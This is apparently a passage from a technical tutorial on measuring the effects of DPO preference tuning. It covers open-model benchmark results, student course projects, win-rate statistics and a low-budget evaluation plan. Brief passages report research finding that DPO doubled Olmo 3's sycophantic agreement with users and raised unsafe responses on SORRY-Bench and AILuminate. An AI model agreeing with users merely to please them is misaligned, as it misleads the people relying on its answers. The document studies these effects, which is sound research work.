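
Ai2 also tested the finished version of Hugging Face's SmolLM2 1.7B under the same conditions as OLMo 2 1B. Its scores of 5.8 on AlpacaEval and 51.6 on IFEval were close to those of the OLMo 2 SFT model, but its safety score of 52.4 was 41 points lower. Ettinger and colleagues mention that the developers of SmolLM2's successor, SmolLM3, used preference tuning, unlike those of most recent reasoning models.

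Olmo 3 uses preference tuning mainly to improve reasoning. For each prompt, the preferred response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B. Further SFT on the 32B model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but DPO on these pairs raised its score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1. Its IFEval score fell by 2 points, which is within sampling error for 541 prompts.

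### Chat gains that come with losses

DPO does not move MMLU scores in a consistent direction. In *OLMo* (2024), DPO raised the first 7-billion-parameter Olmo model's win rate on the original AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 69.3%, but lowered its MMLU score from 47.3 to 46.2. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) applied the Tülu 3 recipe to a different base model. There, DPO added 4.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but lowered MMLU by 2.2 points, too much for sampling error to explain easily. The Moxin and Tülu 3 teams used different MMLU prompts, so the base model may not be the only reason their results differ.

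Even chat benchmark scores can move in opposite directions for the same checkpoint. For AMD's 1.2-billion-parameter version of OLMo, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 1 win rate from 50.1% to 54.2%, but the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 rate fell from 3.9% to 2.4% and the MT-Bench grade from 4.35 to 4.10. GSM8K also fell, from 18.2 to 15.8. Longer responses could explain why the two AlpacaEval rates moved in opposite directions. But each AlpacaEval change is less than two standard errors if the wins are independent, so DPO may have had little effect on either rate.

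Whether DPO appears to improve safety can depend on the benchmark. Olmo 3 7B Think's safety average rose by 1.9 points after DPO. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested the released checkpoints on two other sets of harmful prompts, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and found that DPO increased the share of unsafe responses in both the Think and Instruct versions. The Instruct model gave unsafe responses to 4.8% of AILuminate prompts after SFT and 9.8% at the end of training. The Tülu 3 safety average gives credit for answering harmless prompts. If the Olmo 3 average does too, it can rise even when the model answers more harmful prompts.

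A suite can also miss a change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often Olmo 3 7B agrees with users for the sake of agreeing. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning, but no benchmark in the Olmo 3 chat suite tests for this behaviour directly. The preference data included 125,000 pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models and 125,000 pairs labelled by a GPT judge. Training on the Qwen pairs alone led to more sycophantic agreement than training on the judged pairs alone.

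### Changing only the data or the starting point

The recipes above differ in base model, size, data and settings all at once. A shared benchmark can reveal that one gained more than another, but it cannot identify the cause. For that, researchers have to hold most things constant. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the same OLMo 2 1B SFT model with DPO on five preference data sets:

| Preference data | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
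|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.1 |
| TuluDPO | 50.4 | 41.8 | 44.4 |
| ORPO | 49.4 | 41.7 | 44.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 49.5 | 41.2 | 43.7 |
| HelpSteer | 43.7 | 40.5 | 43.8 |
| CodePref | 40.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 |

Changing the data raised the GSM8K gain from 3 points to 13 but moved MMLU by less than 2. It is still unclear which property of the data matters, because the sets differ in size, prompts and responses.

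Scores also depend on the evaluation harness. Ai2 reports 52.1 on GSM8K for what appears to be the same SFT model that scores 37.2 in the table. A student who compared Ai2's 52.1 with the DPO model's 50.4 in the table would conclude that DPO had slightly damaged the model's arithmetic, although the score rose by 13 points when both models were tested in the same harness.

The starting point can matter as much as the preference method. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO and several variants in three set-ups: after SFT, directly on the pretrained model, and on a model that its developer had already instruction-tuned. They used 13 benchmarks: MT-Bench and 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, truthfulness, knowledge and question answering. An earlier version, *Insights into Alignment* (2024), gives detailed scores for Mistral:

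| Training | Average of seven reasoning tests | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, then DPO | 68.3 | 30.6 |
| DPO without SFT | 70.6 | 36.0 |

CPO, a variant that needs no reference policy, averaged 69.1 on the reasoning tests without SFT. Skipping SFT therefore changed the scores more than switching between these two methods did. That isn't enough reason for students to skip SFT, because these tests mostly have fixed answers and measure little of how well the model holds a conversation. SFT on unsuitable data can lower such scores before preference training begins.

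Saeidi and colleagues found that preference methods helped with mathematics but brought limited gains in complex reasoning. OLMo 2 1B fits this pattern. During DPO, its GSM8K score rose by 7 points and its BigBenchHard score by only 0.2.

They also found that a subset of the training data often gave nearly the best results. Lambert and colleagues, by contrast, saw clear gains from larger preference sets, but only when the extra pairs used new prompts. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs with the same prompts made almost no difference. A student with a small budget should therefore choose many different prompts over several pairs per prompt.

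### What a class run lacks

Tülu 3 8B was trained on about 939,000 SFT prompts and 271,409 preference pairs. In 19,444 of those pairs, one response came from the team's own SFT model and the other from a different model. These on-policy pairs train the model on its own responses, and adding them raised the average score. The HH pairs in CS336 contain only responses from other models.

The team also searched for settings that worked. In one experiment, it started from an early SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback with different methods:

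| Method | β | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model before preference training | | | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.1 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |

These DPO runs all used the same learning rate. Only two of the 11 runs in the full search, which also included PPO and SimPO, beat the SFT model. Cutting the number of passes from three to one turned a loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 1.6. A student whose single DPO run fails to improve on SFT has therefore learned little about whether DPO could work with that model and data.

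Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

L = −log σ((β/|y⁺|) log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − (β/|y⁻|) log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)])

- |y⁺| and |y⁻| are the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses in tokens.
- The other symbols have the same meaning as in the ordinary DPO loss.

When both responses are 50 tokens long, a β of 5 has the same effect here as a β of 0.1 in ordinary DPO. If a student copied the published value of 5 into ordinary DPO, the coefficient would be 50 times too large for such a pair.

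Learning rates don't transfer reliably either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the OLMo 2 models needed significantly higher learning rates than the Tülu 3 recipe used for Llama 3.1.

One final DPO run for Tülu 3 8B took 10 hours on eight H100 GPUs. That would cost $160 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume for their own costs, which is within the CSE 5525 budget. Repeating the run and testing the results is the expensive part. The Tülu 3 team trained its 8B SFT model with five random seeds and kept the best. During reinforcement learning, it tested a checkpoint every 100 steps and chose the final one for its scores on MATH and IFEval, so the last gains on these two benchmarks may be slightly inflated. The Olmo 3 developers compared several learning rates and amounts of preference data, and asked the candidate models informal questions before choosing one.

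### How newer suites have changed

The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 chat suites both include AlpacaEval 2 but not MT-Bench. Lambert and colleagues added a second judged benchmark, HREF, to their unseen evaluations. It covers 11 kinds of task, including summarising and fact checking, and has reference answers written by people. They doubted that a judge alone would suit tasks with short factual answers, so they tested several scoring methods against human choices and picked the best for each task. Llama 3.1 70B judges nine of the tasks and is given the reference answer for seven of them. For the other two tasks, fact checking and open questions, a program measures how similar each response is to the reference. The combined method agreed with human choices 69.4% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

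The two judged benchmarks ranked Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in opposite orders. Tülu 3 scored higher on AlpacaEval, 34.5 to 24.2, but lower on HREF, 32.7 to 38.5. The team suggests that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of request. A win on AlpacaEval should therefore not be taken to mean that a model is better at chat in general.

The Olmo 3 chat suite does not include HREF. Most of the benchmarks added to the suite, including AIME, LiveCodeBench and the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, are scored by comparing answers with a fixed key or by running code. AIME has few questions, so the suite samples 32 answers to each.

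For base models, Ettinger and colleagues explain their choices in more detail. Small models often score no better than chance, and noise can hide small differences between them. The team therefore averaged related benchmarks, used more questions for noisy ones and removed some altogether. For small experiments, it replaced accuracy with a measure that can change even when every answer is still wrong:

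bits per byte = −log₂ p(a|q)/B

- p(a|q) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer a after question q.
- B is the length of the answer in bytes.

If the answer is "72", which has two bytes, and its probability rises from 1/16 to 1/4, bits per byte falls from 2 to 1. The model may still write a different number, in which case accuracy would not show the improvement. A student can use bits per byte to compare base models that score near the floor, but it is less suitable for comparing SFT with DPO, because DPO can make a reference answer less likely just by changing how the model phrases its responses.

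## What student projects reported and how much of it is noise

Student teams often have time for only one or two attempts at a training run, while the developers of an open recipe can repeat a run until the settings work. Final reports that Stanford has published from its 2025 CS224R course show what teams concluded from so few runs. The teams started from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, and most used the course's data (SmolTalk and UltraFeedback) and its scorer, the Nemotron 70B reward model. But each team chose its own test prompts, opponent model, training settings and decoding settings (which control how the model picks each token and when it stops).

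The reports are therefore observational evidence. If two teams' DPO models score differently, any of those choices could be the reason. The reports are also unreviewed coursework, and the public ones with win-rate tables are not a random sample of the class.

### One base model, very different win rates

The table gives SFT and DPO win rates from seven projects, including Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira's *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* (2025). All the projects used Nemotron as the scorer except the curriculum project, which used GPT-4o-mini as a judge. A dash under "Prompts" or "Decoding" means the team's description of its evaluation omits that detail. Two figures in one cell are for two versions of the model.

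| Project | Comparison model | Prompts | Decoding | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO against ORPO and other methods | Base model | 1,000 | Up to 512 tokens | 54.1%, 83.5% | 58.6%, 63.5% |
| | The team's SFT model | 1,000 | Up to 512 tokens | | 52.3%, 57.4% |
| Curriculum with reranking | Base or Instruct model | – | – | 80.3% | 86.0% |
| Length penalty | Instruct model | – | Beam search | 43.8%, 54.9% | 59.3% |
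| Best-of-four sampling | Base model for SFT, SFT model for DPO | – | Up to 1,024 tokens | 94.5% | 62.0% |
| Synthetic preferences | The team's SFT model | 400 | – | | 52.5% |
| Curriculum | The team's SFT model | 100 | – | | 56%, with 2% ties |
| Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira | Base model | 50 | – | 82% | 82% |

A high win rate over the base model is easy to get, because an untuned model often fails to answer like an assistant or to stop. The ORPO team's two SFT versions show how much basic formatting matters. (ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimization, adds a penalty on rejected responses to the SFT loss and needs no reference policy.) The first version won 54.1% of comparisons with the base model. The second, trained on prompts and responses joined into one sequence with an end-of-turn marker, won 83.5%. This 29-point difference is larger than any DPO gain in the table.

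Direct comparisons of DPO with SFT show much smaller effects, from 52.3% to 62.0%. These figures are also the relevant ones for course projects, where students usually want to know how DPO compares with SFT.

Three win rates from the ORPO project are hard to reconcile. Its better SFT model beat the base model 83.5% of the time, and one DPO model beat that SFT model 52.3% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so the DPO model should beat the base model about 85% of the time, but the team measured 58.6%. With 1,000 prompts the standard error is 1.6 points, so prompt sampling cannot explain the gap. The comparisons may have differed in some setting, or DPO may have slightly improved many responses and ruined others, which then lost to both opponents. Reading the prompts where the SFT model beat the base model but the DPO model did not would help distinguish these explanations.

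### Equal win rates and misleading ranks

Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira found that their SFT and DPO models each beat the base model on 41 of 50 prompts. The 95% interval for each win rate runs from about 69% to 90%, so either model could still be substantially better than the other. The two models may also have won on different prompts.

The SFT model did better on their other measures. GPT-4o-mini graded responses to 200 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5 and gave the SFT model the highest scores for helpfulness, relevance, factuality and harmlessness. They also ran HELM, a suite of standard benchmarks, on the base model, the SFT model, the DPO model and three more DPO models. For those three, Gemma 3 12B had rewritten the preferred responses in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive style.

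| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| SFT | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| DPO | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| DPO, sycophantic | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The scores of 78% before DPO and 56% after it are the fraction of the other five models that each model outperformed, averaged over the benchmarks. They are not accuracies. Every column therefore averages 0.5, and one model can rise only if another falls. A model that answered one more question correctly than each of the others on every benchmark would score 1.0. The table can be used to rank these six models, but not to tell how far apart they are. To measure DPO's effect on accuracy, a student would need the underlying benchmark scores.

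The sycophantic model's win rate is more informative despite the small sample. It beat the base model on only 13 of 50 prompts, too few to be likely by chance if the two were equally good. The cause is less certain because the stylised models also had a lower β and shorter training than the ordinary DPO model.

### Rankings that depend on a few prompts

Another team compared ordinary DPO with an adversarial variant. On 200 prompts, ordinary DPO had 150 wins (a score of 0.75) and the variant had 154 (0.77). On a later set of 400 prompts, ordinary DPO had 46 wins (0.1150) and the variant had 45 (0.1125).

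Neither result established which model is better, so the reversal needs no explanation. The evidence for the variant is strongest if it won all 150 prompts that ordinary DPO won, plus four more. Even then, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided 12.5% of the time, as in the four-prompt safety example. If the models disagreed on more prompts, the evidence would be weaker. On the 400 prompts, the two models differ by only one win.

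The curriculum project introduced preference pairs from easiest to hardest. Its model beat ordinary DPO 57 to 43, and ordinary DPO beat SFT 56 to 42 with two ties. In either matchup, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 19% of the time. With only 100 comparisons per matchup, the results justify testing the curriculum again, but not the team's conclusion that it improves alignment.

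In the synthetic-preferences project, Nemotron scored pairs of the DPO model's own responses, and the team trained on the resulting preferences. The new model beat the DPO model 53.7% of the time, with a reported 95% interval from 50.6% to 56.8%. An interval that narrow requires about 1,000 independent comparisons, but the team reports using 400 prompts and leaving out ties. With 400 comparisons, the interval would run from 48.8% to 58.6% and include 50%. The interval for the 56.4% win rate against the SFT model would still exclude 50%. Nemotron, the reward model that labelled the training pairs, also judged both comparisons, so the win rates are better evidence that the model learned Nemotron's preferences than that it improved for users.

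When a leaderboard has a pass mark, a single prompt can decide whether a model passes. A team that tested DPO and two related methods, XPO and IPO, scored 0.0975 with its best DPO model on a leaderboard where passing required 0.1. With 400 prompts, that is 39 wins, one short of passing. A model with a true win rate of exactly 10% would score 39 or lower nearly half the time. The team was more careful with its smaller runs, where XPO scored 0.0350 and DPO 0.0275, and attributed the three-win difference to chance.

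### What changed between the two leaderboards

Overfitting to the first set of prompts is unlikely to explain the fall from 0.75 to 0.1150, because other teams' scores also fell. The best ORPO model scored 0.725 on the old leaderboard and 0.1900 on the new one. The XPO team reports that its DPO and XPO models comfortably beat the baselines on the old leaderboard but stayed below 0.1 on the new one. The expected score also fell, from 60% in the course handout to 0.1.

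These facts suggest that the test changed. A much stronger opponent would explain the lower scores, and a different scorer might too. The student accounts are not enough to tell which changed. One describes GPT-4 as the judge, another refers to a model judge, and a third assumes that Nemotron did the scoring. Scores from the two leaderboards therefore cannot show whether a model improved or declined between submissions.

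The length limit on responses mattered as well. The ORPO team submitted the same weights to the new leaderboard with two different limits:

| Model, trained on up to 512 tokens | Limit of 512 tokens | Limit of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1575 (63 wins) | 0.0650 (26 wins) |
| ORPO | 0.1900 (76 wins) | 0.0675 (27 wins) |

Doubling the limit cut each model's wins by more than half. The DPO change is about four standard errors and the ORPO change about five, even without allowing for the shared prompts. The team suggests that the models became incoherent beyond the length used in training. Retraining with 1,024 tokens brought ORPO back to 0.1825 but raised DPO only to 0.0800.

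ORPO leads DPO by 13 wins, or 1.2 standard errors, with a 512-token output limit and by one win with a 1,024-token limit. Both leads are far less certain than the effect of the limit itself. A student who compared a DPO model at 1,024 tokens with an ORPO model at 512 would probably have attributed a difference caused by the output limit to the training method.

### Choosing responses with the scorer that grades them

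The team that combined a curriculum with reranking reported a 95% win rate, one of the highest in these projects. Its DPO model with the curriculum won 90% of comparisons when it gave a single response per prompt. For reranking, the team sampled three or five responses to each prompt, kept the one Nemotron scored highest, and used Nemotron again to compare it with the opponent's single response.

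This kind of selection raises the win rate even if training achieved nothing. Suppose the trained model and the comparison model are identical, every response is an independent sample, and no two scores are equal. One side samples n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, while the other side samples only one response.

1. The scorer has rated n + 1 responses to the prompt, all from the same distribution.
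2. Each of them is equally likely to have the highest score.
3. The opponent's response is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and otherwise the selected response wins.

win rate = n/(n + 1)

The model with more attempts wins 75% of the time at n = 3, 80% at n = 4 and 83% at n = 5. These rates hold for any distribution of scores, even if the scorer assigns random numbers, because the same scorer picks that model's best response and then decides which model wins.

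When the models differ in strength, the size of the effect depends on how the scores are distributed. In a common version of the Bradley–Terry model, each score is a fixed quality plus random noise, and selecting the best of n multiplies the odds of winning by n. A win rate of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so selecting the best of 3 raises the odds to 27 to 1, or a win rate of 96%. The reported 95% is therefore no higher than we would expect from selection by the scorer.

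The best-of-four project shows the same effect. Its DPO model beat the SFT model 62% of the time with one response and 93.5% of the time with the best of four. The formula predicts 87% for the best of four, so it is only a rough guide.

Reranking can also improve the responses themselves, because Nemotron's scores partly reflect quality. The best-of-four team read samples and found less repetition and fewer invented facts after reranking, although errors remained. The team's leaderboard score rose from 46 to 80 wins out of 400. If the leaderboard used a scorer other than Nemotron, this increase is better evidence of improved quality than the 93.5% figure.

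A fair test would use one scorer to select the responses and another to grade them, or give the opponent the same number of attempts. Two identical models would then each win half the time. The student should also describe the winner as a system made of a small model and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, because the score depended on both.

The paper is also unclear about which model the 95% was measured against. The team names Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct as the comparison model in the introduction, but the evaluation section and results table list Qwen 2.5 0.5B, which is the name of the untuned base version. The result would be far more impressive against the instruct model.

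### A base model at exactly 50%

The length-penalty project has a similar ambiguity. Its author reports win rates against the instruct model:

| Model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B, untuned | 50.0% |
| SFT without a length penalty | 43.8% |
| SFT with a length penalty | 54.9% |
| DPO | 59.3% |
| GRPO | 61.1% |

An untuned model should usually lose to the version that Alibaba tuned to follow instructions. Even if the two were equally good, a test with 1,000 prompts would give exactly 500 wins only 2.5% of the time. The reported 50% is more likely an assumed value than a measurement. A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50% by definition, and the author may have entered that as a baseline.

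If so, the other rows can be read in two ways. The opponent may have been the base model throughout, in which case 59.3% for DPO is low compared with the 80% or more that other teams reached against the base model with SFT alone. Or the opponent may have been the instruct model, with only the first row a placeholder, in which case DPO nearly met the course's 60% target. The claim that SFT without the penalty fell below the base model also depends on the first row. Students can prevent this confusion by recording the exact model identifier with every response and measuring the baseline the same way as any other model.

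The gap between DPO and GRPO is also uncertain. Even with 2,000 prompts, a difference of 1.8 points would be only 1.2 standard errors if the outcomes were independent.

### Comparing two models prompt by prompt

Most of these reports give one percentage per model and omit which prompts each model won. Using that information often makes a comparison more precise without extra evaluation runs. The student runs both models on the same prompts against the same opponent, records a win or a loss for each, and counts the prompts that both models won, both lost, only the first won, and only the second won. The following numbers are invented.

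| | SFT wins | SFT loses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO wins | 160 | 62 |
| DPO loses | 38 | 140 |

DPO wins on 222 of 400 prompts (55.5%) and SFT on 198 (49.5%). On 300 prompts the models have the same outcome, so these prompts do not affect the difference. The comparison depends on the other 100:

d = (b − c)/n

SE = sqrt(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

- d is the difference between the two win rates.
- b is the number of prompts that only the DPO model wins, here 62.
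- c is the number that only the SFT model wins, here 38.
- n is the total number of prompts.

The difference is 6.0 points with a standard error of 2.5, so the approximate 95% interval runs from 1.1 to 10.9 points. If the student treated the two win rates as independent, the standard error would be 3.5 points and the interval would include zero. With fewer than about 25 disagreements, an exact sign test, like the coin-toss calculation for the adversarial variant, is safer than this interval.

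The same reasoning gives the number of prompts to collect beforehand. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the student needs about

n = 7.85 · (D − δ²)/δ²

where D is the share of prompts on which the models have different outcomes. A pilot run of 100 prompts gives a rough estimate of D.

| Share of prompts with different outcomes | To detect 5 points | To detect 2 points |
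|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 prompts | 1,950 prompts |
| 25% | 780 prompts | 4,900 prompts |
| 40% | 1,250 prompts | 7,840 prompts |

The middle row also applies when the scorer compares DPO with SFT directly and never declares a tie. Distinguishing a win rate of 55% from 50% takes about 780 prompts, and distinguishing 52% from 50% takes about 4,900. None of the seven projects reports a prompt count anywhere near 4,900, and DPO's win rate was between 52% and 58% in all but one of the direct comparisons.

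### Variation that more prompts do not remove

An interval calculated from prompts applies only to the two sets of weights compared and the decoding settings used. It does not show whether another run of the same recipe would give the same result.

When a model samples its responses, its outcome on each prompt depends partly on chance. Two identical models that each have an even chance of winning on every prompt would have different outcomes on half of them, which removes the advantage of pairing. Sampling several responses per prompt and averaging their outcomes reduces this variation. Always taking the most likely token nearly eliminates it but tests a different way of using the model. The length-penalty project used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step and can encourage repetition in open-ended text. Its SFT model answered a question about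 buying a house with "Confidence: 95%" over and over, a fault that may come partly from decoding.

Unlike random variation, a change of decoding settings can shift the true win rate. The best-of-four team tried three temperatures, got win rates of 93.0% at 0.25, 93.5% at 0.6 and 87.5% at 1.0, and called 0.6 the best setting. If the team used 200 prompts, which is consistent with the rounded figures, the first two temperatures differ by one win. Only the drop at 1.0 is large enough to suggest a real effect.

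The training seed determines the order of the examples and other random choices during a run. None of the win-rate tables here compares runs that differ only in their seed. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira ran two independent training cycles on UltraFeedback but report one set of scores. If several DPO runs start from the same SFT model, the uncertainty in their average win rate is roughly

total SE = sqrt(SEₚ² + τ²/s)

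- SEₚ is the standard error from sampling prompts and responses.
- τ is the standard deviation of the true win rate across training seeds.
- s is the number of seeds.

If SEₚ is 2.5 points and τ is 2 points (an illustrative value), one run has a total standard error of 3.2 points. Testing that run on ten times as many prompts reduces the total to 2.2 points, but more prompts can never bring it below 2 points, because only more runs with different seeds reduce the error from τ.

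Hochlehnert and colleagues' comparison of computing clusters measured variation in evaluation, not in DPO training, so it can't be used to estimate τ. A student has to estimate τ from repeated runs, and three runs give only a crude estimate.

Repeated runs help only if the student reports all of them. If five runs differ only by chance, the best will on average score 1.16 standard deviations above their common mean. The Tülu 3 developers kept only the best of their SFT seeds, which is reasonable when choosing a model to release, but the best run's score overestimates what the recipe usually achieves.

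### An evaluation for a course budget

The following plan is for a team that has trained a 0.5B model with SFT and wants to know whether DPO improved it.

1. **Set aside prompts before training.** The team removes 1,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback data, using 200 to choose settings and 800 for the final comparison. It checks that neither group appears in the training file.
2. **Train three DPO models.** All three start from the same SFT model and differ only in their seed. The team chooses β, the learning rate and the number of passes beforehand with the 200 prompts.
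3. **Fix the decoding.** Every model uses the same template, temperature and token limit and writes one response per prompt. The team saves the model identifier and settings with each response and counts those that reach the limit or repeat themselves.
4. **Compare each DPO model with the SFT model.** Nemotron scores the responses, and the team reports all three win rates, their average and the average response lengths. For the interval, it calculates the share of the three DPO models that win on each prompt and divides the standard deviation of these shares by √800.
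5. **Use a second scorer.** A judge from another model family compares one DPO model, chosen at random, with the SFT model on 200 of the prompts in both orders. Two students also label 50 random pairs without knowing which model wrote which response.
6. **Check for losses.** The team runs GSM8K, IFEval and XSTest on all four models, after confirming that the SFT model scores clearly above the minimum on the first two. It sorts the XSTest responses into refusals, failures and real answers.

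With the 800 prompts, a team would usually detect a true win rate of 55% but not one of 52%. If the interval includes 50%, the team should report the interval and say the comparison was inconclusive.

The estimates below price GPU time at 2 dollars an hour, the rate that Ettinger and colleagues assumed for an H100.

| Item | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two additional DPO runs | 5.5 hours, at the ORPO team's 2 hours 44 minutes per run | 11 dollars |
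| Responses from four models | 12,440 responses of up to 1,024 tokens; under 2 hours at an assumed 2,000 tokens per second | 4 dollars |
| Nemotron scores for the final comparison | 3,200 calls | Free within the course's 100,000 calls |
| Second judge | 400 comparisons at AlpacaEval's price | Under 5 dollars |

Excluding the first DPO run and the search for settings, the total is about 20 dollars, a fifth of the 100-dollar credit in CS224R. To detect a 52% win rate, a team could score all four models on 4,900 prompts with 19,600 calls, still within the free allowance, but it would have to hold back more of its preference data and spend about two more hours generating responses. If money or time runs short, the team can drop IFEval before the second and third seeds, because with only one seed it cannot tell an effect of DPO from chance.
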